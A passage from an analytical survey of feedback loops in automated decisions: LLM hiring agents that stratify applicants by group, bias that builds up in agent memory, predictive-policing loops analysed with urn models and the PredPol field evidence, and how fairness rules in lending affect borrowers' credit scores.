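Wu and colleagues also tested five of the models on 400 separate vacancies, with no earlier rounds to learn from. The stratification index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They call this well below the random baseline, but that baseline, 0.25, is for 40 jobs. Over 400 jobs, chance differences mostly even out, and random assignment would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 0.23, when it answered directly, and its variation between runs was only 0.30. It may well have started with a bias that early successes then reinforced. For most of the other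 models, there is good evidence that the bias formed during the run.

### Single-prompt benchmarks rank the models differently

Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors in every family the researchers compared. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which was at about the level of random assignment. The newer models do better on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer ambiguous questions. Models with better BBQ scores tended to stratify more, so a company that chose its hiring agent by BBQ score would have tended to pick one that stratified more.

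Newer models are better at most things, including learning from a record of results, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why they stratify. An older model can look fair in the game because it ignores what happened in earlier rounds. So the result doesn't mean that training a model to avoid stereotypes makes it stratify.

Newer audits still test one decision at a time. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, varying only the person's name. It found a small effect in hiring, where names that suggest a white man scored lowest. Each decision came from a single call to the model with no record of earlier decisions, so the benchmark can't detect a bias that forms over 40 rounds.

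### What reduced stratification

Asking the models to reason in writing before each choice usually lowered the index a little, often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference for three of the four models tested. For the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, the index fell to 0.91, still above the human level. The models also stratified without the hiring story. The average index was 1.13 when they resettled refugees and 1.26 when they assigned military conscripts, although neither version awarded points. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also stratified when they ran as agents that reasoned and then acted through a tool.

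When only 10% of hires succeeded, the models tried more groups, especially if they reasoned first. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with written reasoning and 1.23 without it. When success rates instead varied by job, from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's score rose back to between 0.60 and 0.82.

More information about individuals also helped. In the refugee game, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70. Adding hair color and tattoo shape, which should have no bearing on how well someone settles in, still lowered it by 0.42. So some of the improvement came from giving the models something other than ethnicity to explain the results with. An irrelevant trait could then become the next basis for unfair treatment.

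Wu and colleagues also tried four changes to the instructions. Three appealed to fairness by telling the model to be fair, calling equality one of its own values, or calling equality a value of the city. These sometimes helped, but much less than the fourth, which added diversity to the goal itself. With that goal, almost every model except Gemini scored below random assignment. A model can score this low by deliberately rotating groups through the job types, which spreads them more evenly than chance would.

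Unlike the uncertainty bonus in Li and colleagues' résumé screening, a diversity goal rewards an even spread no matter how much the agent already knows. When the researchers secretly made each group best at one type of job, the diversity goal led to fewer successful hires. An employer that knows little about its applicants might accept this for a while, but it would need a way to decide when to drop the goal.

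### How much the game shows

Stratifying does not lower the models' performance here. Any way of assigning the jobs produces 36 successes in 40 on average, so regret is zero. A model that keeps hiring Tufa doctors is following its instructions, and an employer would see no warning sign in its results.

Wu and colleagues tried to show that the problem persists when the groups differ. They gave each group a success rate of 90% in one job type and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each job. The models were right 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, hardly better than guessing. The researchers blame poor exploration, but the test is nearly impossible because telling 90% from 85% with reasonable confidence takes about 350 hires per group in each job type, and 80 rounds provide an average of five. The models erred by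 acting on differences that their data could not support.

A real employer would see résumés as well as group labels and wait months to learn whether a hire had worked out. Slow feedback would delay both the bias and any correction.

The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, and the trend toward more stratification may not have continued since. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models on a different task. Agents in invented groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When agents lost nothing by giving points away, the group label alone produced strong favoritism in most models. When agents could keep points for themselves, the label's median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2, and most of the favoritism came from what the agents had seen in earlier rounds.

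GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after live play. But it reacted strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history of groups favoring their own members, so it still learned from group behavior. These models might also still stratify in the hiring game, because predicting who will succeed is different from choosing whom to favor.

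### Hiring agents with memory

Companies increasingly give agents a long-term memory, which could carry a bias from one conversation to the next. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated a recruitment agent that remembers whom each recruiter has shortlisted. In one test, the agent reordered a list of ten men and ten women to suit the recruiter. For recruiters who had previously shortlisted men, the men's share of attention, a measure that gives more weight to higher positions, rose from 53% to 58%. For those who had shortlisted women, it fell from 52% to 40%. The agent also wrote its own search instructions, and 60.5% of them mentioned a gender preference. Removing explicit references to gender reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

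Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, followed six models with three memory systems over 100 exchanges. Simulated users sometimes included prejudiced asides in their requests, such as blaming a setback on a particular group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the agent's decisions without saving the test to its memory. The agent's bias grew over time and spread to unrelated subjects. A standing instruction to be fair had a small effect that faded. Attaching a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it cut the buildup by more than half.

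In both studies, the bias came from people's past choices or remarks. Unlike the models in the hiring game, neither agent drew false conclusions from the results of its own decisions. But the memory studies show that once a bias is in an agent's records, it can persist and spread, whatever its source.

Evidence from real employers is less direct. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes a study of 4 million applications in which AI screening tools recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates for many job postings. The data predate the rise of ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, so they cannot show how agents with memory behave. But 156 employers shared 42 models, and an applicant rejected by one employer was more likely to be rejected by another that used the same model, so one biased model can hurt an applicant's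 chances at more than one employer.

### Bias that appears only in groups of agents

A company might test each of its agents separately, find no bias, and still get a biased result when the agents interact. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair named a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds. Most groups soon agreed on a single letter without being told to.

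The agents could choose only Q or M, so each letter should have won about half the time. Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first rounds, which is consistent with no preference. By the third round it chose M 56.3% of the time, and the groups went on to favor M. The bias came from how agents reacted to a mixed record. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents used M, the others met it more often and switched to it too.

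Ashery and colleagues tested letters rather than social groups, and leave conventions about gender or race to later work. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents, in which Madigan and colleagues also found a bias that no single agent accounted for.

The agents in the letter game were unbiased only while their memories were empty. An auditor could have found the bias in a single agent by filling its memory with mixed records, swapping the letters and comparing the choices. In the hiring game, most models seem to become biased against whichever group happens to be unlucky, so swapping labels would not be enough. The auditor would have to measure how much one failed hire changes the agent's later choices.

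## Predictive policing that learns from its own patrols

Many police departments have used software to forecast where crime will happen and then sent patrols there. The software learns from police records, and officers add to those records in the places they visit. One recorded crime can bring more officers to a neighborhood, where they may record more crime, much as one failed hire could turn an agent against a whole group in the hiring game.

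Police records measure crime only indirectly, because an incident enters them only if somebody notices it and writes it down. Residents report some incidents, as when a burglary victim calls the police. Officers discover others on patrol, as when they find drugs during a stop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported from discovered incidents because officers have to be present to discover anything. A neighborhood without patrols produces no discovered incidents, however much crime it has, just as refused applicants produce no repayment records. Its residents can still report crimes, and much of the dispute over predictive policing is about how far their reports keep the forecasts accurate.

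### PredPol's aftershock model

The best-known system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. It came out in 2011 and was reportedly the most widely used system of its kind, according to The Markup (2021), a news organization that later analyzed millions of its predictions. PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block. Its forecast for box $n$ at time $t$ is

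$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the box's background rate of crime, and the sum runs over the times $t_i$ of past incidents in the box. On average, each incident sets off $\theta$ further crimes, and $\omega$ controls how quickly this effect fades. If $\theta$ is 0.3 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day, a burglary today raises the forecast by 0.03 crimes a day. The increase halves about every seven days and adds up to 0.3 crimes. The police patrol the boxes with the highest forecasts.

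This makes sense for burglary, since burglars often return to the same area. But the formula treats every incident alike. If an officer makes a drug arrest in a box where the software sent her, and the arrest goes into the data, it raises the forecast as much as a burglary that a resident reported.

### An urn that counts discovered crimes

Ensign and colleagues use a much simpler model to prove that such a loop can run away. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching area for the day. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same color. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

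Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. The urn has no tendency to settle there. Area A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution,

$$x_\infty \sim \text{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls at the start. If each area starts with one ball, every split is equally likely, and there is a one-in-five chance that one of the areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If A starts with 300 balls and B with 100, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more heavily, A's share almost always ends up within about four points of 75%. The longer record makes the result more predictable, but it is still wrong. An officer who ignored the urn and tossed a coin each morning would eventually learn that the areas are the same.

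Now suppose that a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. With 100 balls of each color this comes to 10/21, or 47.6%. The new balls pull A's share below half, so the officer visits A less often, and A's share of the new balls falls again. Whatever the split, A gets a smaller share of the new balls than of the visits, so its decline never stops.

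This shift can be extremely slow. If both areas start with 100 balls, A still gets between 47% and 48% of the visits on average after ten years, and chance typically moves the split by about three points in either direction. A city with hundreds of officers collects records much faster, and software that discards old incidents has less history to outweigh new ones. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They modeled two parts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of them based on those rates.

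### Adding residents' reports

Real systems also use reported incidents, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the rates at which visits lead to discoveries, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the rates at which residents report crimes. The software gives discovered incidents a weight of $w_d$ and reported ones a weight of $w_r$, which add up to 1. Area A's share of patrols then settles at

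$$x^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + \kappa - \sqrt{(1+\kappa)^2 - 4\kappa\lambda^*}\,\right]$$

with

$$\kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B - d_A)}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{r_A}{r_A + r_B}$$

If residents report crime accurately, $\lambda^*$ is the correct share for A. The parameter $\kappa$ is the volume of reports relative to the gap in discoveries between the areas, and the result is closer to $\lambda^*$ when $\kappa$ is larger.

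Take crime rates of 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, and assume that both reports and discoveries match them. A should get 0.1/0.4, or 25%, of the patrols. With equal weights, $\kappa$ is (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 2, so

$$x^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,3 - \sqrt{9 - 2}\,\right] \approx 0.177$$

| Weight on discovered incidents | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.7% |
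| 0.9 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0% |

The share drops because B's higher crime rate counts twice in the discoveries, since each visit finds more crime and the officer visits B more often. With the correct split and equal weights, A adds 0.05 to the records each day from reports and 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 from discoveries, totaling 0.0625. B adds 0.15 from reports and 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 from discoveries, totaling 0.2625. A therefore supplies only 19% of the new records, although it has 25% of the crime.

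Reports help most when the areas have similar crime rates. When the rates are 10% and 11%, equal weights give A 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. When the rates are the same, any weight on accurate reports is enough to bring the patrols to an even split. But as Ensign and colleagues point out, forecasts are useful precisely when crime rates differ, which is also when the loop causes larger errors.

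### Correcting for where the patrols went

The urn goes wrong because it counts discoveries without considering how many visits produced them. The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software drops 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. With $x$ as A's share of patrols, the chances of adding a ball become

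$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \quad \text{for A}, \qquad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x \quad \text{for B}$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same in both, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates. The filter in effect gives each discovery less weight where there are more patrols, much like the reweighting of approved borrowers. When the data also include reported incidents, the filter applies only to discovered incidents.

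Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm. They simulated a year of patrols in Oakland 300 times, retraining the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio. With it, they were still noisy but centered on that ratio. A department could use the filter without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the algorithm's input data.

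The correction assumes that a visit reveals crime at its true rate in every area. If two areas have equal crime but officers in A record twice as much of it per visit because they stop more people, the corrected urn will send two-thirds of the patrols to A. The correction also requires some patrols in every area and reliable records of where officers were sent and which incidents they discovered. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail when reports and discoveries do not track the true crime rate. Their model also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols.

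### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) drew attention to the feedback loop with a simulation. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived in Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. In Ensign and colleagues' version of the data, the area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, but estimated drug crime was only 1.6 times as high in the first area.

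Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal. This disparity arose without feedback, because the model repeated the pattern in its data. They then added feedback by raising the crime count in each targeted location by 20% and passing the extra crimes to the algorithm on later days. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted locations widened.

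The strength of that feedback is unclear. *Human in the Loop*, Isaac's 2018 doctoral dissertation, describes the step differently, as a 20% chance each day that officers discover additional crimes in a targeted location. Where recorded crime is rare, that could add far more incidents than a 20% increase. The study is also purely hypothetical. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* describes how Oakland's police considered PredPol and turned it down.

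PredPol's defenders made the more basic objection that the company said it used neither arrests nor drug offenses. Lum responded in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The Oakland data were crime reports that included incidents without an arrest, and she considers them very similar to PredPol's usual data. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police. Another objection was that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing. Her reply is a fair defense of a rough estimate, but it can't show that the estimate is right for any particular neighborhood.

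The company's statement about drug offenses was also false for at least one customer. The Markup found nearly 9,600 PredPol predictions of drug-related offenses in Piscataway, New Jersey, and many predictions there labeled "DUI/DWI/Traffic".

### How far reported crime limits the loop

Defenders of predictive policing have a better argument about burglary and car theft, because victims report these crimes and the data depend much less on where officers go. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) accept that a feedback loop may be possible even with these data, but say it would favor places where residents call for help. Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol.

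The urn model partly supports them. If the weight on discovered incidents is near zero, patrols end up close to where the reports are. But residents don't report crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated Bogotá, Colombia, to test how this affects forecasts. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents and publishes results by district. Across districts, 5% to 18% of residents were victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims reported it.

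The researchers simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on about four years of it. On each of 189 later days, the model picked 50 hot spots from a grid of one-kilometer squares. They repeated the simulation 50 times. Given data on all crimes, the model picked about the right number of hot spots in every district. With only reported crimes, it picked 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, the district with the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate, and 126% in Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. Replacing the aftershock model with a simple moving average gave similar results.

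Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district. To fix that, the city would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately.

Akpinar and colleagues did not include feedback from patrols, so the harm in their simulation is present from the start, and an auditor could find it then with a good survey of victims. Adding that feedback does not remove the error. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate of 0.2, officers discover crime equally well in both, and residents of A report crimes half as often as residents of B. With equal weights on reports and discoveries, the urn settles with a third of the patrols in A instead of half. The officer's discoveries could have shown that the areas are alike, but she makes more of them in B because she is sent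 there more often because of the reports. Ensign and colleagues' filter raises A's share only to about 37%.

Policing also affects how much crime residents report. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per capita was associated with a rise of about 1.5% in the reporting rate for household larceny, which would strengthen the loop only slightly. He also cites research on Milwaukee, where 911 calls from minority neighborhoods fell by a net 22,200 after police officers beat Frank Jude. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) summarizes related studies in which residents' willingness to report depended more on whether they saw the police as fair than on whether they saw them as effective. If heavy patrolling erodes that trust, recorded crime can fall while actual crime doesn't, and the software will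 direct officers away from people who need them.

It is not obvious which groups predictive policing harms. Akpinar and colleagues note that in one US study, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Police using forecasts based on such reports could therefore send too many patrols to some Black neighborhoods and too few to others.

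Deterrence can counteract the feedback loop, because if patrols prevent more incidents than they discover, records in the patrolled area shrink and the software sends officers elsewhere. In a randomized experiment in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. But an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell, so a department can't count on deterrence.

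The defenders are probably right that a runaway loop is unlikely for burglary and car theft, where most records come from victims. The danger is much greater for drug possession, traffic violations and other offenses that officers mostly discover themselves. But even without a loop, forecasts from reported crime can be unfair for years, as the Bogotá simulation illustrates.

### The Los Angeles trial

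The best field evidence comes from *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which tested whether PredPol's algorithm could forecast and prevent crime. The experiment ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a human crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

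At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime.

Brantingham and colleagues later used the trial to look for racial bias in arrests. Across the three divisions, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). The total number of arrests was also about the same, but there were nearly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days.

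| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figure of 57 is adjusted for the smaller number of algorithm days there. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's accuracy. Its boxes had two to three times as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower. This explanation is reasonable, but it is weaker if the crime count includes crimes that officers discovered themselves. Heavier policing would then raise both the crime and arrest counts, so arrests per crime could stay flat even if officers were making more discretionary arrests.

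The racial comparison inside the boxes (p = 0.40) is based on few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the boxes on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. The margin of error on that six-point difference is about eleven points, so the algorithm could have raised the Black share substantially or lowered it slightly.

Isaac disputes the finding, pointing out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and that many of the arrests had nothing to do with burglary or car theft. Both criticisms are sound, but his own reanalysis is weaker. He converts arrests into rates per 100,000 residents and finds a significant increase for Black people in the boxes, but he appears to run the statistical test on the rates as if they were counts. In a division with 6,000 Black residents, nine arrests would become 150, which makes a small sample look like a large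 one. The conversion is also unnecessary, because each division had the same residents on both kinds of day. He also compares arrest rates before and after PredPol arrived, but reports the same rates for two divisions, 427 rising to 644, with different percentage increases.

The trial could detect a large, immediate change in who gets arrested when the algorithm replaces an analyst. But the analysts' maps may have been just as skewed as the algorithm's, so comparing the two could not show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased. The trial also did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests are only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, by the paper's figures.

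Most importantly, the comparison could not have detected a feedback loop, because each division switched between the algorithm and the analyst from one day to the next. Both used records of the same streets, so an incident that officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map the next morning. If patrols were gradually distorting the records, both kinds of map would have shifted together. To detect a loop, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for months or years and compare the forecasts with a survey of victims.

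### What deployed predictions looked like

The Markup analyzed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021. Gizmodo had found the predictions in unsecured online storage. The Markup ranked each jurisdiction's census block groups, areas of 600 to 3,000 people, by the number of predictions they received. In 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the 5% of block groups with the most predictions had a higher proportion of Black residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The same was true of Latino residents in 21 jurisdictions. Low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, and White residents were overrepresented in the least-targeted areas in 28.

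These are counts of jurisdictions, and the relationship within a typical one was weak. The median correlation between an area's predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and for its white population it was −0.26. In one extreme case, a block group of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in under two years, or 19 a day. PredPol said the department had mistakenly set up too many daily shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

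The company's chief executive said that areas got more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's data can't be used to check this because they include no measure of crime independent of the police. But a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would have exposed Indianapolis's Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap that made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

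A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the predictions. In Plainfield, New Jersey, one of only two departments that gave The Markup any data on this, officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, although the records may be incomplete. The Markup also found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the departments that supplied arrest data. Many deployed systems may have influenced patrols too little to create much of a loop, in which case the software may also have been of little use.

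The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) returned to Plainfield to check accuracy. Of 23,631 predictions for places that officers hadn't patrolled, fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. A forecast for one block on one shift will usually be wrong, so a comparison with randomly chosen blocks would have been more informative. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters left out patrolled places because, when an officer visits and no crime occurs, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the officer prevented the crime. An auditor therefore needs records of patrols as well as predictions, but most departments refused to release these records or said they didn't have them.

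### Current use

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. Los Angeles had stopped using its software in April 2020, and in The Markup's data, the records for 20 of the 38 departments end before late January 2021. Wired reported that SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was acquiring some of its technology. SoundThinking also sells ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product that grew out of HunchLab, one of PredPol's early competitors. In August 2025, the British government announced that it wanted an interactive map of England and Wales by 2030 to predict where crime is likely to happen. The European Union bans some predictions about whether an individual will commit a crime, but the ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places.

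Law enforcement now uses prediction to target vehicles as well as neighborhoods. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country with license-plate readers. An algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route seems suspicious. Agents may then alert local police, who often stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view.

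If the results of these stops feed back into the algorithm, the urn model without residents' reports fits this algorithm better than it fits PredPol. A burglary victim will call the police even if no patrol was nearby, but contraband in a car that nobody stopped usually has no victim to report it. Much would depend on whether agents record stops that turn up nothing. A system that counts only seizures will favor the routes it already monitors most. One that tracks seizures per stop avoids that mistake, but it still gets no data on the kinds of drivers it never flags.

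Researchers are still working on the problem of unreliable records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, treats the police database as a complete record of crime and assumes the same reporting rate in every neighborhood. It does not model the effect of patrols on crime. The researchers list these choices as limitations and expect that the systems' bias could reverse direction over longer periods. FairSense, a tool for simulating long-term unfairness, also includes a policing case.

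*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) audits the crime records instead of the forecasts. Its method groups areas with similar crime patterns and identifies those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. An area may stand out because residents distrust the police, officers classify incidents differently, or the level of crime is different. The researchers stress that the method can't estimate how much crime is missing from the records. A police department could use it to decide where to survey victims first, which would be much cheaper than surveying hundreds of small areas.

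## How lending decisions change borrowers

Police patrols mainly distort the records about a neighborhood, but a loan also raises or lowers the borrower's own credit score. A lender can therefore satisfy a fairness requirement by approving more people from a group and still leave that group with lower credit scores than before. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens.

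### A one-step model

Their model covers a single round of lending. Each applicant has a credit score $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of a group with that score. The lender approves a fraction $\tau(x)$ of the applicants with score $x$, who repay with probability $\rho(x)$. It expects each loan to earn

$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

where $u_+$ is the profit on a repaid loan and $u_-$, a negative number, is the loss on a default. The borrower's score changes on average by

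$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

where $c_+$ is the gain after repayment and $c_-$ the drop after a default. Refused applicants keep their scores. The group's mean score therefore changes by

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Suppose that a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, the values that Liu and colleagues use in their experiment. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Group B has three kinds of applicant:

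| Share of group B | Chance of repaying | Average score change per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −37.5 |

Lending to the top 20% raises the group's mean score by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points. Lending to the top 50% adds another 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 points, for a total of 12.75. If the lender approves 90%, the extra loans change the mean by 0.4 × (−37.5) = −15 points, leaving it 2.25 points below where it started.

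The outcome curve plots the change in the mean score against the approval rate. It rises and then falls because the lender approves the safest applicants first. Its slope at any point is the expected score change of the next person approved.

Liu and colleagues compare every policy with the most profitable one. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Only the top 20% of group B meet that threshold, so the lender makes the most money by approving only them.

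| Approval rate in group B | Change in mean score | Name of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 | Baseline |
| Between 20% and 56% | Above +10.5 | Relative improvement |
| Below 20%, or between 56% and 84% | Between 0 and +10.5 | Relative harm |
| Above 84% | Below 0 | Active harm |

In another group, A, 90% of applicants repay with probability 0.95 and the other 10% with probability 0.5. If a lender approves 90% of each group, group A's mean score rises by about 57 points, while group B's falls by 2.25. An auditor who compared approval rates would find nothing wrong, because equal rates satisfy demographic parity exactly.

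### When the fairness criteria help and when they harm

A lender that must satisfy a fairness criterion will presumably choose the most profitable policy that satisfies it. In this example, the choice depends on the size of group B.

| Group B's share of applicants | Approval rate in B under demographic parity | Change in B's mean | Approval rate in B under equal opportunity | Change in B's mean |
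|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | −2.25 | 93% | −3.35 |
| 30% | 90% | −2.25 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 40% | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +12.75 |

Parity requires equal approval rates, so the lender can raise the rate from 50% to 90% only by doing so in both groups. Each extra loan in group A earns 0.75 times the profit on a repaid loan, and each extra loan in group B loses 1.5 times that profit, so the increase is profitable if group A is more than twice as large as group B. The smaller the group the rule is meant to protect, the less the lender loses on bad loans to it. If group B is more than half the size of group A, the lender cuts approvals in group A instead. When group B makes up 40% of the two groups combined, it gets the best possible outcome, but only 50% of group A gets loans instead of 90%.

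Equal opportunity works the same way, except that the lender matches approval rates across groups only among good borrowers. It can also overshoot. When group B makes up 20% of applicants, the lender approves 94% of the good borrowers in group A, and it has to approve 93% of everyone in group B to reach the same rate among that group's good borrowers.

Liu and colleagues prove that parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline, and that neither is better in general. They also identify a case that favors equal opportunity. In this case, the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group B's is shifted downward, repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in group B who scores above the group's average would raise that average. Equal opportunity then leads to improvement whenever parity does, and for some group sizes it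 leads to improvement while parity leads to decline.

Equal opportunity can also make a lender approve too few applicants from the disadvantaged group. Parity never does this as long as the profit-maximizing lender approves a smaller share of that group than of the other. Suppose that in the disadvantaged group, B, 40% of applicants repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.1, while in group A half repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7. The profit-maximizing lender approves 40% of group B and 50% of group A. This gives loans to 86% of the applicants in B who would repay but only 56% of those in A, so by this measure B is the favored group. If B is a minority, the cheapest way to equalize the two percentages is to cut B's approval rate from 40% to 26%, which reduces the rise in its mean score from 25.5 points to about 17.

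### Why the profit-maximizing lender does not cause a decline

A lender that cares only about profit never lowers a group's mean score if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. Such a lender makes only loans with positive expected score changes, so their combined effect on the group can't be negative. The condition holds in the example, where the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to expect a profit and the borrower needs only a 67% chance to expect a higher score.

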